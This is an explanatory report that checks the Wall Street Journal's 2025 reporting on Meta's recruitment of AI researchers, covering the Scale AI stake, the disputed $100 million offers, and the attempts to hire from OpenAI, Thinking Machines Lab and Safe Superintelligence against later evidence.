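# The Wall Street Journal's Reporting on Meta's Recruitment of AI Researchers in 2025

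## Why Meta began recruiting, and the Scale AI deal that brought in Alexandr Wang

In the spring and summer of 2025, Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, tried to hire dozens of sought-after artificial intelligence researchers away from its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did much of the recruiting himself. Fortune (2025) reported that on June 30 he put the company's AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Alexandr Wang, who had been head of the startup Scale AI, Meta's first chief AI officer. The lab's stated goal is to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans. The Wall Street Journal covered the recruiting campaign closely, relying mostly on unnamed sources. More than a year later, much of what those sources said can now be checked.

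The competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Training such a model takes months on huge numbers of chips, and no company can afford many failed attempts, so each wants people who have done it before. Few people have, since only a handful of companies have had the computers to learn on. *It's Known as 'The List'*, a June 2025 Journal article by Ben Cohen and colleagues, described Zuckerberg's list of researchers he wanted to recruit. They typically had doctorates from places like Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, and many had picked their subject a decade earlier, when it looked obscure or even dead. They all knew each other. One person told the Journal that the best of them had built up "tribal knowledge" that outsiders find almost impossible to reproduce.

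AI researchers are cheap compared with chips. Zuckerberg wanted a team of roughly 50. If each had received $100 million, and not all of them did, the total would have been $5 billion over several years, while Meta planned to spend around $70 billion on AI in 2025 alone.

### Llama 4 and the delayed flagship

Meta already let anyone download its Llama models for free. In April 2025 it released two new ones under the name Llama 4. They did well at first on a popular chatbot leaderboard, but it then emerged that Meta had entered a version customized to score well there, not the model it had released. The leaderboard's representatives said that Meta should have made this clearer, and Zuckerberg acknowledged that the entry was specially optimized.

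Meta did not release Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, that spring. On May 15 the Journal reported, in *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*, that Meta had moved its internal target from April to June and then to "fall or later". Engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify a release. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4 and were considering "significant management changes". Eleven of the 14 researchers on the original 2023 Llama paper had left the company. Meta declined to comment.

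In May 2025, it was less obvious than it seems now how far behind this had left Meta. The same article reported that OpenAI was running late with GPT-5 and Anthropic with a larger Claude model, and some researchers wrongly took the delays as a sign that the whole field was slowing down. A general slowdown also would not explain why some of Meta's own researchers deleted Llama 4 from their LinkedIn profiles, as Cohen and colleagues reported in June. According to the newsletter article *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, unnamed employees told Fortune in April that Meta's AI lab was "dying a slow death", and Joelle Pineau, who had led AI research for eight years, stepped down the same month.

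### The Journal's articles and their sources

Three reporters, Meghan Bobrowsky, Berber Jin and Ben Cohen, wrote much of the Journal's coverage. Its main articles on the subject in 2025 are:

- May 15: *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*.
- June 10–11: reporting on the terms of the Scale AI deal.
- June 22: Bobrowsky, Jin and Cohen, *Zuckerberg Leads AI Recruitment Blitz Armed With $100 Million Pay Packages*.
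- June 27: Cohen and colleagues, *It's Known as 'The List'*.
- June 30: Bobrowsky, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces New Meta 'Superintelligence Labs' Unit*.
- August: reporting on Meta's approach to the startup Thinking Machines Lab, and Bobrowsky's *Meet TBD Lab, Meta's Superintelligence SWAT Team*.

Bloomberg, not the Journal, broke the story, reporting over the weekend of June 7–8 that Meta was considering a large investment in Scale. Bloomberg and The New York Times then reported that Wang would join Meta as part of the deal and lead a new team, as Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset* recounted at the time. Bloomberg's report, which OODA Loop excerpted, also said that Meta aimed to hire about 50 people and that Zuckerberg was moving desks at headquarters so that they would sit near him. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly forming an 'AI Superintelligence' team* summarized the two outlets' findings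 about the dinners at Zuckerberg's homes, the group chat named "Recruiting Party", and the offers worth seven to nine figures. It also credits Bloomberg with reporting his motive, which was frustration with Llama 4 and the public's response to it. These details were published nearly two weeks before the Journal's long features of late June.

Most of the Journal's claims rest on "people familiar with the matter", meaning people who had access to the facts and whom the paper judged credible. Readers don't learn who these people are or what they stand to gain. An engineer annoyed with management or a manager trying to build support for a reorganization could have leaked the Behemoth delay. The claim that executives blamed the Llama 4 team is weaker still, because the Journal attributes it to "people familiar with their views", which makes it a secondhand account of what the executives think.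 Agreement between newspapers is limited confirmation, since two reporters may have called the same source.

Some of the coverage is better supported. For the June 30 article, the Journal had seen the internal memo announcing the lab, as eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* notes. A memo can be self-serving, but there is little doubt about what this one contained. The Scale deal is also a good test of the unnamed sources, because the companies announced the terms within days of the leak.

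### What Scale sold, and what Meta paid

Wang was a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he started Scale with Lucy Guo in 2016. Its first business was labeling pictures for self-driving cars. Workers drew boxes around pedestrians and dogs so the software could learn to recognize them. Language models brought a bigger market, because even after a model has learned from text on the web, people still have to show it what a good answer looks like, whether in code or prose. By 2025 Scale had more than 100,000 contractors doing this kind of work, and its customers included OpenAI, Google and Meta.

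On June 10 and 11 the Journal reported that Meta would pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, in shares without voting rights, and that the cash would go to Scale's existing shareholders. The Information, a technology news site, put the price close to $15 billion and repeated that figure in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The companies announced the deal on June 12. The Associated Press put the price at $14.3 billion in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025), and Scale's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini (2025) put it at $14.35 billion. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) confirmed that Meta paid in cash and that its stake carried no votes. The lawyers' notice adds that Scale would distribute the proceeds to shareholders and holders of vested equity (stock the employee already owns), who would also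 keep their holdings. The Journal's sources were right about the terms and closer on the price than The Information's.

The value of the whole company follows from the price of the part:

$14.3 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion

This matches Scale's statement that the deal valued the company at over $29 billion. A $15 billion investment would have valued it at about $30.6 billion.

A year earlier, investors had valued all of Scale at $13.8 billion, less than Meta paid for just under half of it. At that valuation, a 49% stake would have cost about $6.8 billion, so Meta paid a premium of some $7.5 billion. Part of the premium may reflect ordinary growth, and part the closer commercial relationship the two companies announced. Much of the rest appears to be what Meta paid to hire Wang, whom Cohen and colleagues called one of the priciest hires of all time. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer'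 Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) estimated that Wang's own cash and equity in the deal were worth more than $5 billion.

### Hiring through investment

Meta bought 49% of Scale AI to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Technology companies had been making similar deals for about a year. In these deals, a large company buys a minority stake in a startup or pays to license its technology. The startup passes much of that money to its investors and staff, who might otherwise object to losing their leaders. The founders, and any colleagues the buyer wants, then resign and join the large company. What remains of the startup continues under a new chief executive, and the deal is not formally an acquisition.

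Meta also had an antitrust reason not to buy Scale outright. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that Meta had deliberately limited its role in the company to avoid scrutiny from the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US agencies that police mergers. The commission was suing Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and a judge had yet to rule. Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, which also helped, because the US requirement to notify the agencies before a large share purchase applies to voting shares. Regulators could still object, as Axios pointed out at the time.

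Axios and O'Brien both compared the deal to earlier ones. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection AI, along with other staff, and Inflection's investors got an immediate return. Google hired the leaders of the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept. In these cases the buyer wanted the core of the team, and Inflection, for one, continued as a smaller company with a different business. Meta, by contrast, took only about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees along with Wang, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Meta also became the largest outside owner of a supplier that was still operating, and Wang stayed on the supplier's board. Newcomer headlined its article on this unusual arrangement *Wang Sells But Keeps Control of Scale AI*.

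That created a problem that the earlier deals had to a lesser degree, if at all. A lab that hires a data firm shows it unreleased model outputs and the criteria for judging them, from which a competitor could infer a good deal about what the lab is building. Meta's shares gave it no vote on how Scale was run. But Scale's founder and director now ran AI at Meta, and OpenAI and Google had to decide whether they were comfortable with that.

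### What happened to Scale

They were not, and both looked for other suppliers once the deal became public, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. The investor research site Sacra reports in *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back. Scale's competitors noticed within days. Garrett Lord, whose company Handshake was just entering the business, told Newcomer that inquiries had reached "a whole new level". In July 2025 Scale laid off staff and said it was not profitable. It blamed overhiring and shifts in the market.

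Despite the departures, it is unclear whether the deal damaged Scale's business. Jason Droege, who replaced Wang as interim chief executive, shifted investment from data labeling to building AI applications for large companies and government agencies. Scale told Forbes that its revenue was just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million in 2024. Sacra, however, estimates that Scale's revenue had already reached an annual rate of $1.5 billion by the end of 2024, which would make 2025 a bad year. The company's figures deserve more weight than an outside estimate, but the deal came in June, and a full-year total could hide a decline in the second half.

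Scale has continued to turn away from the labs. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interpreted the choice as a commitment to corporate customers. In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that produces data for frontier labs, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*. Faisal still lists OpenAI and Google among the labs this team serves, so the 2025 break may not have been complete. Scale's last confirmed valuation is still the $29 billion implied by Meta's purchase, according to the Chinese financial news service 新浪财经 (2026) in *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官*.

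### The account Zuckerberg and Wang gave in 2026

In October 2026 Zuckerberg and Wang described how their partnership began on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the story for Fortune. In April 2025, shortly after Llama 4 came out, Zuckerberg started asking people for advice. Wang was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask whether he had time for a call. Zuckerberg recalled that the call lasted about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

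The memo's first principle was "talent density", the idea that a lab needs very good people rather than many people. The second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4" and that he was ready to rebuild the team. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), the podcast's page for the episode, calls the result a "complete talent reboot".

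This confirms the core of what Bloomberg and the Journal had reported from unnamed sources, that the leadership was unhappy with Llama 4 and began hiring because of it. Wang told another interviewer, David Senra, that the deal took only five or six weeks from the first call, according to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). Counting back from June 12 puts that call at about the end of April. So when the Journal wrote on May 15, 2025 that Meta was contemplating management changes, Zuckerberg already had Wang's memo and was probably well into negotiating to hire him, which the sources either did not know or did not pass on.

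The two men are not neutral witnesses. The episode appeared on the day Meta introduced Muse Wonder, the first model from the new lab that the company calls frontier-class, and that success made it easier to tell a favorable story about the lab's founding. Still, their version is more candid on one point than what Meta said in 2025. The company's statement on the Scale deal put the joint work on producing training data first and Wang's move second. Zuckerberg said he had needed someone who could recruit the best researchers and convince them to leave their labs.

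## The offers to OpenAI researchers and the dispute over $100 million

Wang's hiring gave Meta's new lab a leader, and Zuckerberg was already looking for people to work in it. Bobrowsky, Jin and Cohen reported in *Zuckerberg Leads AI Recruitment Blitz* that he had contacted hundreds of researchers, engineers, product specialists and entrepreneurs himself, many of them by email or WhatsApp. Some didn't believe the messages came from him, and one person who thought it was a hoax didn't reply for several days.

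Cohen and colleagues reported that he found candidates partly by reading technical papers, and that recruiters also look up how often other scientists cite a candidate's work. However, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their researchers on access-restricted floors, often with the blinds drawn, and labs that guarded their work so closely were unlikely to publish the best of it. A candidate's papers could therefore be years behind what the candidate knew.

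Zuckerberg discussed the names with two Meta executives in the "Recruiting Party" group chat. MSPoweruser's *Mark Zuckerberg Leads "Fantastic 50" AI Hiring Spree as Meta Pursues Superintelligence* identifies them as Ruta Singh, who led recruiting, and Janelle Gale, the head of human resources. According to Cohen and colleagues, the three went through hundreds of candidates and considered whether each would prefer an email, a text or a WhatsApp message. Zuckerberg met candidates at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe and invited some to Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, The Spokesman-Review reported. Other chief executives also courted researchers in person, including OpenAI's Altman, who had invited potential hires to play poker at his house in San Francisco.

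According to Engadget, Bloomberg and The New York Times first reported that Zuckerberg kept a personal list of targets. Cohen and colleagues at the Journal added its nickname, The List, and named some of the people they associated with it, including Lucas Beyer, who works on models that handle images and text together; Yu Zhang, then at OpenAI, who specializes in speech recognition; and Misha Bilenko, who specializes in large-scale machine learning. They do not say that they saw a document, or how many names were on it. The List may have been more a running collection of names than a fixed roster.

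### Researchers who moved together

Some of the candidates had lived in the same group houses in San Francisco. Cohen and colleagues reported that the candidates told each other who was joining Meta and who else was on The List. Some negotiated as "package deals", while others used an offer from Meta to get a better one from their own employer.

This made the first few hires especially valuable to Meta, and part of what it offered each of them was for the other researchers who might follow. Researchers deciding whether to join a new lab want to know who else will be there, and at the start almost nobody has joined. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025), a reprint of a Washington Post story, Amy Anton, who recruits AI specialists for the investment firm Lightspeed Venture Partners, compared a famous hire to a star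 quarterback who draws other players to the team.

In late June 2025, Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai agreed to join Meta as a group. They had left Google DeepMind in 2024 to set up OpenAI's Zurich office. According to the staffing company KellyOCG, the Journal called their move to Meta a "recruiting coup". When Beyer looked for work at the big AI employers in 2018, all of them made him offers except Meta, which never replied.

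Four more OpenAI researchers, Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren, signed with Meta on Friday, June 27. The Information and Bloomberg reported the news, not the Journal. Fortune (2025) carried Bloomberg's report, which cited unnamed people with knowledge of the signings. Zuckerberg confirmed all four names three days later in the memo that announced Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### How many came from OpenAI

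Outlets disagreed about how many former OpenAI employees Meta had hired. In *Mark Zuckerberg has a literal list of AI all-stars*, Paoli (2025) counted five in the memo. eWeek and The Washington Post counted seven. The Verge later wrote, in an article reposted by TechYes, that Meta had hired as many as 10.

Fortune (2025) published the whole memo, so anyone can check. It names 11 new researchers and engineers, not counting Wang and Nat Friedman, the former GitHub chief executive who came to run the lab's products and applied research. Zuckerberg gave each of the 11 a line or two of biography:

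- **OpenAI, by name (5):** Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shengjia Zhao.
- **OpenAI, by product only (2):** Huiwen Chang, who helped create GPT-4o's image generation, and Ji Lin, who worked on o3, GPT-4.5 and several other OpenAI models.
- **Google DeepMind (2):** Jack Rae and Pei Sun.
- **Anthropic (1):** Joel Pobar.
- **Sesame, a voice AI startup (1):** Johan Schalkwyk.

The memo names seven researchers from OpenAI, though searching it for the word "OpenAI" misses Chang and Lin and gives five. It omits Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, and adding them gives 10, which matches The Verge's figure. Zuckerberg wrote that more people would join in the coming weeks, which may be why he left those three out.

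The biographies also reflect a gap at Meta, which had not yet released a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Of the seven people from OpenAI, all except Chang had worked on its o-series reasoning models.

### What people said about the pay

The public argument over pay started on June 17, when Sam Altman said on his brother Jack's podcast, *Uncapped*, that Meta was making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team". He described signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay of more than that. Fortune (2025) and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted the remark.

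Fortune (2025) had mentioned nine-figure packages, meaning at least $100 million, a week earlier, so the size of the offers was not news. Altman added the term "signing bonus", which is money paid just for joining. He presumably heard about the offers from employees who were deciding whether to stay, and they had an incentive to mention the largest number they could. Altman also had reasons to repeat it. If everyone thinks researchers who leave for Meta got $100 million, they look bought, and anyone Meta then approaches with $10 million may feel insulted.

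The Journal's two late-June features used the more careful term "pay packages", which covers salary, bonuses and stock over several years. Cohen and colleagues wrote that Zuckerberg was offering $100 million packages to "a select few superstars" and that not everyone on The List would get that much. Other outlets soon dropped these distinctions. Newser's *Zuckerberg's 'List' Has Silicon Valley Buzzing* (2025) summarized the same article as a story about $100 million salaries, which would come to $400 million over four years.

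Beyer responded to the rumors on X, confirming that the three researchers from Zurich were going to Meta and adding, "No, we did not get 100M." Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* recounts that he also called the story of a $100 million sign-on bonus "fake news". Because Beyer knew what he had agreed to, his statement is the best evidence about those three people. He did not give the real figure, and his statement doesn't show what anyone else received.

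Meta's executives faced the same question from their own staff. The Verge reported that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told employees at a meeting in late June that Altman was being dishonest. Bosworth suggested that only a few people in senior leadership roles might get offers of that size, and said that the terms were a mix of things, not a signing bonus. Most of the employees there earned far less, so he had good reason to play the offers down.

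At the beginning of July, Wired reported larger offers, of up to $300 million over four years, to some of the OpenAI researchers Meta was pursuing. Fortune (2025) described packages of the same size that could pay more than $100 million in the first year. The Journal later reported larger offers too. Jacobs, in *Silicon Valley's AI boom turns into a battle for brains*, drew on a later Journal feature and gave the terms as more than $300 million over four years, with a third of it in the first year. Meta disputed the $300 million figure.

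Zuckerberg responded in mid-July in an interview with The Information. He said that "a lot of the numbers specifically have been inaccurate" but agreed that the best people commanded "an absolute premium". He did not say which numbers were wrong or by how much.

### Three ways to get to $100 million

Much of this dispute comes from people using "$100 million" to mean different things. Each of the contracts below could appear in a headline as a "$100 million offer".

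| What Meta promises | First year | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| A $100 million package, paid in equal yearly parts | $25 million | $100 million |
| A $300 million package, with a third paid in the first year | $100 million | $300 million |
| A $100 million signing bonus, plus $100 million a year | $200 million | $500 million |

The last row takes Altman's description literally, and is slightly low because he said the yearly pay was more than the bonus. Nobody else reported offers to OpenAI researchers on that scale in June. He may have combined a signing bonus and first-year pay into one figure, which is easy to do in conversation.

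Stock blurs the difference further. Promised shares normally vest only after an employee has stayed for a while, but Fortune reported that the stock in Meta's top packages often vested immediately. Suppose a researcher gets $80 million in shares that vest on arrival and $20 million in salary and cash bonuses over the first year. Bosworth could truthfully say that this is not a $100 million signing bonus, but it would look very much like one to an OpenAI manager trying to keep the researcher, so the two sides may have been arguing about the same contracts.

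Stock also makes the totals uncertain. Axios noted that the packages leaned heavily toward it, so their value would fall with Meta's share price.

The reported pay of two named recruits helps in assessing the dispute, although neither came from OpenAI. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, got about $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's AI models team, got a multiyear contract worth $200 million. Bloomberg also put Pang's offer at tens of millions of dollars a year. Both figures can describe the same deal, since $200 million over four years would be $50 million a year.

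The Journal's basic claim, that Meta offered a small number of people packages worth $100 million or more over several years, therefore holds up. Several newspapers reported it, two of them with names attached, and neither Bosworth nor Zuckerberg flatly denied it. A few people could probably also earn about $100 million in their first year, though this rests on unnamed sources and Meta contested the largest totals. Altman's claim that Meta offered $100 million signing bonuses to a lot of people rests almost entirely on his own word. Someone may have had such an offer, but no recipient has publicly said so.

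### Researchers compared with hardware

Researchers were cheap next to data centers even at the largest sums reported. Wired's $300 million, averaged over four years, is $75 million a year, which gives an upper bound for the team of 50:

50 × $75 million = $3.75 billion a year

That is about 5% of Meta's $70 billion capital spending plan for 2025. The actual cost was surely lower, because most of the 50 would not have received the maximum. If Meta had paid everyone a third of the package in the first year, it would have spent $5 billion, or about 7% of the plan. Meta's actual capital spending was close to the plan. Witman puts it at $72.2 billion for 2025 and the company's forecast for 2026 at $130 billion to $145 billion, so the same level of pay would be an even smaller share in 2026.

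The comparison excludes recruitment costs that were not part of employees' contracts. Adding the premium of about $7.5 billion in the Scale deal to the upper bound gives $11.25 billion, or nearly 16% of the 2025 capital spending. Meta also reportedly invested billions in Friedman's venture capital firm to recruit him. Meta still spent much less on people than on hardware, but the difference was smaller than salaries alone suggest.

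Avi Goldfarb, who studies AI at the University of Toronto's business school, compared the $100 million figure with Meta's 2024 profit of $62.4 billion. If the right person could raise that profit by 10%, or about $6.2 billion, $100 million would be too little. But Goldfarb added that nobody knows how much AI will change such a business, so it is not obvious whether these researchers are overpaid or underpaid.

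Zuckerberg told The Information that having the most computing power per researcher helped Meta attract the best people. A small team also helps, because each member gets a larger share of the chips.

### OpenAI's counteroffers

Cohen and colleagues reported that by late June Meta had made offers to dozens of OpenAI researchers, and that OpenAI was responding with "impressive packages". They gave no figures.

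Wired obtained and published a Slack message to employees from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, whom Zuckerberg had also tried and failed to hire. *'I'll fight to keep every one of you'* (Ngo, 2025) dates the message to June 28, after reports that Bansal and the three Zurich researchers were leaving. Chen wrote that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said he and Altman were working around the clock to talk to people with offers, and that they were "recalibrating comp", meaning pay.

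Chen's message to colleagues is better evidence than Altman's podcast remark, because some of them had received offers and would have noticed if he was exaggerating. He did not say how large the offers were, but they were large enough for OpenAI to reconsider what it paid.

Chen wrote that he would fight to keep everyone, but not "at the price of fairness to others". If OpenAI matched a nine-figure offer for one researcher, it would have to explain this to colleagues who had no offer. Meta had the same problem with its existing staff, and Anton thought some of them might leave over it. Altman instead wrote in his own memo to staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", although he too hinted at a review of pay, according to Semafor.

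The June hires had already undercut Altman's claim on the podcast that Meta's offers were failing to win over OpenAI's important people. Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort*, judged on June 30 that he appeared to be at least partly wrong. Zuckerberg soon put one of the departed researchers, Zhao, in charge of the new lab's research agenda, which weakens any reply from Altman that the people who left were not among the best.

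Chen returned to the subject in December 2025, on a podcast with the technology writer Ashlee Vance. Roytburg (2025), in *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'*, reports Chen's claim that Zuckerberg had cooked soup and hand-delivered it to OpenAI researchers he wanted to hire. Chen had since started taking soup from a Korean restaurant to people he hoped to hire from Meta. He put Meta's budget for talent at $10 billion, more than twice the upper bound for a year's pay, but his estimate deserves little weight because he works for a competitor.

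He also said that Meta had gone after half of his direct reports and that all of them had turned it down. This can be true even though at least ten people left OpenAI for Meta that summer. A chief research officer's direct reports are usually senior managers, and most of those who left may have worked at least one level below them. Chen may also have been counting only the people who reported to him in December, which would exclude anyone who had accepted Meta's offer.

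## The attempt to hire from Thinking Machines Lab and the limits of money

On August 1, 2025, the Journal published a long article about why many people outside OpenAI had also turned Meta down. Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, reported that Zuckerberg had offered a few months earlier to buy Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati declined, and in the following weeks Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of the startup's roughly 50 employees, above all Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder. He offered Tulloch a pay package potentially worth up to $1.5 billion. Tulloch refused it, and none of his colleagues left either.

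Some of this was already public. The Verge had reported on June 20 that Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, the AI search company Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, according to Reuters' *Meta Held Talks To Buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, And Safe Superintelligence* (2025). Jin and Hagey acknowledge that Wired had published some details of the approaches to Murati's staff. Other outlets credited the $1.5 billion figure to the Journal.

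Jin and Hagey did not say what Zuckerberg offered for the company. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts the bid at roughly $1 billion, which is hard to believe because investors valued the startup at $12 billion in July 2025, when it raised $2 billion. The $1 billion figure may come from a mix-up with Tulloch's pay.

### What the $1.5 billion meant

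The Journal's sources, people familiar with the matter, described $1.5 billion as the most Tulloch could have earned. He would have had to stay for at least six years and receive top bonuses, and Meta's stock would have had to perform extraordinarily well. Spread evenly, that gives:

$1.5 billion ÷ 6 years = $250 million a year

This is an upper limit, since the term could have been longer than six years. It is more than three times the $75 million a year in the largest offers Wired reported for OpenAI researchers.

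The stock in such offers comes as options that pay out over time, according to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery*. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price set now. If the set price is $100 and the share rises to $150, the option is worth $50, but if the share falls to $90, the option is worth nothing. Meta's shares had just reached a record high, which is a bad time to receive options because a later fall could make them worthless.

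Jin and Hagey do not say how Tulloch's offer was divided among salary, bonuses and stock, or whether the stock consisted of options, so outsiders can't work out what he would have earned if Meta's share price had stayed flat. The reporters call the offer a "billion-dollar package" that could have reached $1.5 billion, which suggests at least the last $500 million depended on things going very well.

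Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the Journal's description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any pay package depends on the stock rising, a point already in the Journal's account. In the remarks the Journal printed, he gave no figure of his own and did not deny that Meta had made Tulloch an offer, that Tulloch had refused it, or that Meta had approached Tulloch's colleagues. Stone also said that Meta was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines, which does not rule out interest a few months earlier.

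### What a co-founder would give up

Co-founders normally own part of their company, so Tulloch was probably weighing $1.5 billion against his own equity as well as a salary. In *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?*, MacLellan (2025) quotes Ajay Agrawal, a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Toronto who had talked with some of the researchers Meta and its rivals were pursuing. He said many of them held equity in a young company and thought it might eventually be worth more than the offer. Equity in a company as large as Meta is much less likely to multiply in value.

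Tulloch's stake is not public, but it is easy to calculate how large it would have had to be to match Meta's maximum:

- At the July 2025 valuation of $12 billion: $1.5 billion ÷ $12 billion = 12.5%
- At a valuation of $50 billion: $1.5 billion ÷ $50 billion = 3%

For Tulloch, one of several co-founders, a 3% stake is more plausible than an eighth of the company. The Next Web says that by November 2025 the startup was reportedly discussing a new investment at $50 billion, a valuation at which 3% would be worth $1.5 billion. New investment dilutes existing owners, so he would have needed somewhat more than 3% beforehand. On financial grounds alone, refusing made sense if he expected Thinking Machines to grow several times over, or Meta's offer to pay far less than its maximum.

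The bet was risky either way. Shares in a private startup are hard to sell, and the company had apparently not reached the higher valuation by January 2026, when Fortune (2026) still valued it at $12 billion.

Pay had mattered to Tulloch before. In 2016, when he worked at Facebook, OpenAI's Greg Brockman tried to hire him as one of its first employees. Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch earned $800,000 a year. OpenAI was offering recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, so he would have lost $500,000 a year. According to Brockman, Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. He didn't join until seven years later, when ChatGPT was a huge success and OpenAI's valuation was soaring. Jin and Hagey tell this story at the end of their article, though it fits poorly with the argument that researchers like him put loyalty ahead of money.

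### Why researchers stayed, lab by lab

That argument is strongest for Thinking Machines. More than 20 OpenAI colleagues had followed Murati there, including John Schulman, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only a few months earlier. Staff at OpenAI had liked her for her emotional intelligence and lack of ego, and at her own company even senior researchers had the plain title "Member of Technical Staff". Palazzolo also reported in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* that every researcher who received an offer declined it. Murati then sent her staff a flattering news report about the attempted raid. The story was good publicity for a startup that had not yet released a product, and readers can't tell whether anyone close to her helped the Journal with it.

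The Journal's unnamed sources gave three reasons why researchers stayed at OpenAI. The researchers thought it was closest to artificial general intelligence, which the Journal defines as a system smarter than a human at most tasks. They also wanted to work at a smaller company and did not want their work to end up in a product that made its money mainly from advertising. These reasons are plausible, but people who have just refused very large offers may prefer to talk about principles than about the raise they got for staying. Mark Chen had told staff that OpenAI was reviewing its pay, so money probably helped to keep some of them.

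Anthropic lost even fewer people. All seven of its co-founders were still there more than four years after they started the company. Many of them had met the chief executive, Dario Amodei, over a decade earlier through effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and some had shared a group house in San Francisco. Some effective altruists worried early on that AI could destroy humanity. Anthropic likewise told Fortune that it kept staff because of its commitment to safety and the quality of its research. But its employees also had equity in a startup worth $170 billion, so Agrawal's argument applies to them as well.

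The Journal knew of two people who had left Anthropic for Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, and both had previously worked at Meta for several years. Shared beliefs may matter less to someone returning to familiar colleagues.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever set up in 2024, protected itself from poaching in a different way. Sutskever hired mostly little-known people whom he could mentor, and he discouraged them from naming their employer on LinkedIn, partly so that recruiters wouldn't find them. Jin and Hagey call the company relatively poach-proof and report that Sutskever had rejected an offer from Zuckerberg to buy it.

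They don't mention that Meta had hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross. According to The Decoder's (2025) summary of a June CNBC report, Sutskever turned down both a buyout and a personal pitch, and Zuckerberg then approached Gross and Nat Friedman. Gross and Friedman were partners in NFDG, a venture capital firm in which Meta reportedly took a stake, according to Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer*. As in the Scale AI deal, Meta combined an investment with a hire, but it invested in Gross's fund rather than the startup he was leaving.

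Sutskever later confirmed the main points, making this one of the best-supported episodes of the campaign. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his company was raising money at a $32 billion valuation when Meta offered to buy it. He refused, but his co-founder, Gross, "in some sense said yes" and got "a lot of near-term liquidity", or money he would not have to wait years for. Sutskever added that nobody else from the company joined Meta. As a rival who had just lost his chief executive, he had reason to say the move was about money, and Gross may see it differently.

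### Why the counts are not acceptance rates

Using the Journal's figures for the first three labs, and the accounts of Gross's hiring for the fourth, Meta's results by the time of the August article were:

| Lab | People Meta approached | People Meta hired |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 100 | At least 10 |
| Anthropic | Not reported | At least 2 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | More than a dozen | None |
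| Safe Superintelligence | At least 2 | 1 |

The Journal's figure of 100 OpenAI researchers counted people Meta had reached out to, for example by WhatsApp, and not necessarily people who received job offers. Ten hires therefore do not mean that 10% accepted and 90% refused. Some of the 100 may never have replied, and Meta may have lost interest in others after a conversation. The number of formal offers would be a better denominator, but the Journal had reported only that there were "dozens" by late June. If there were 40, ten hires would mean that a quarter accepted. Both OpenAI figures are also minimums, and some people were probably still deciding.

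There is no figure for how many Anthropic employees Meta approached. Meta may have hired only two because Anthropic's staff were loyal, or because it approached fewer of them.

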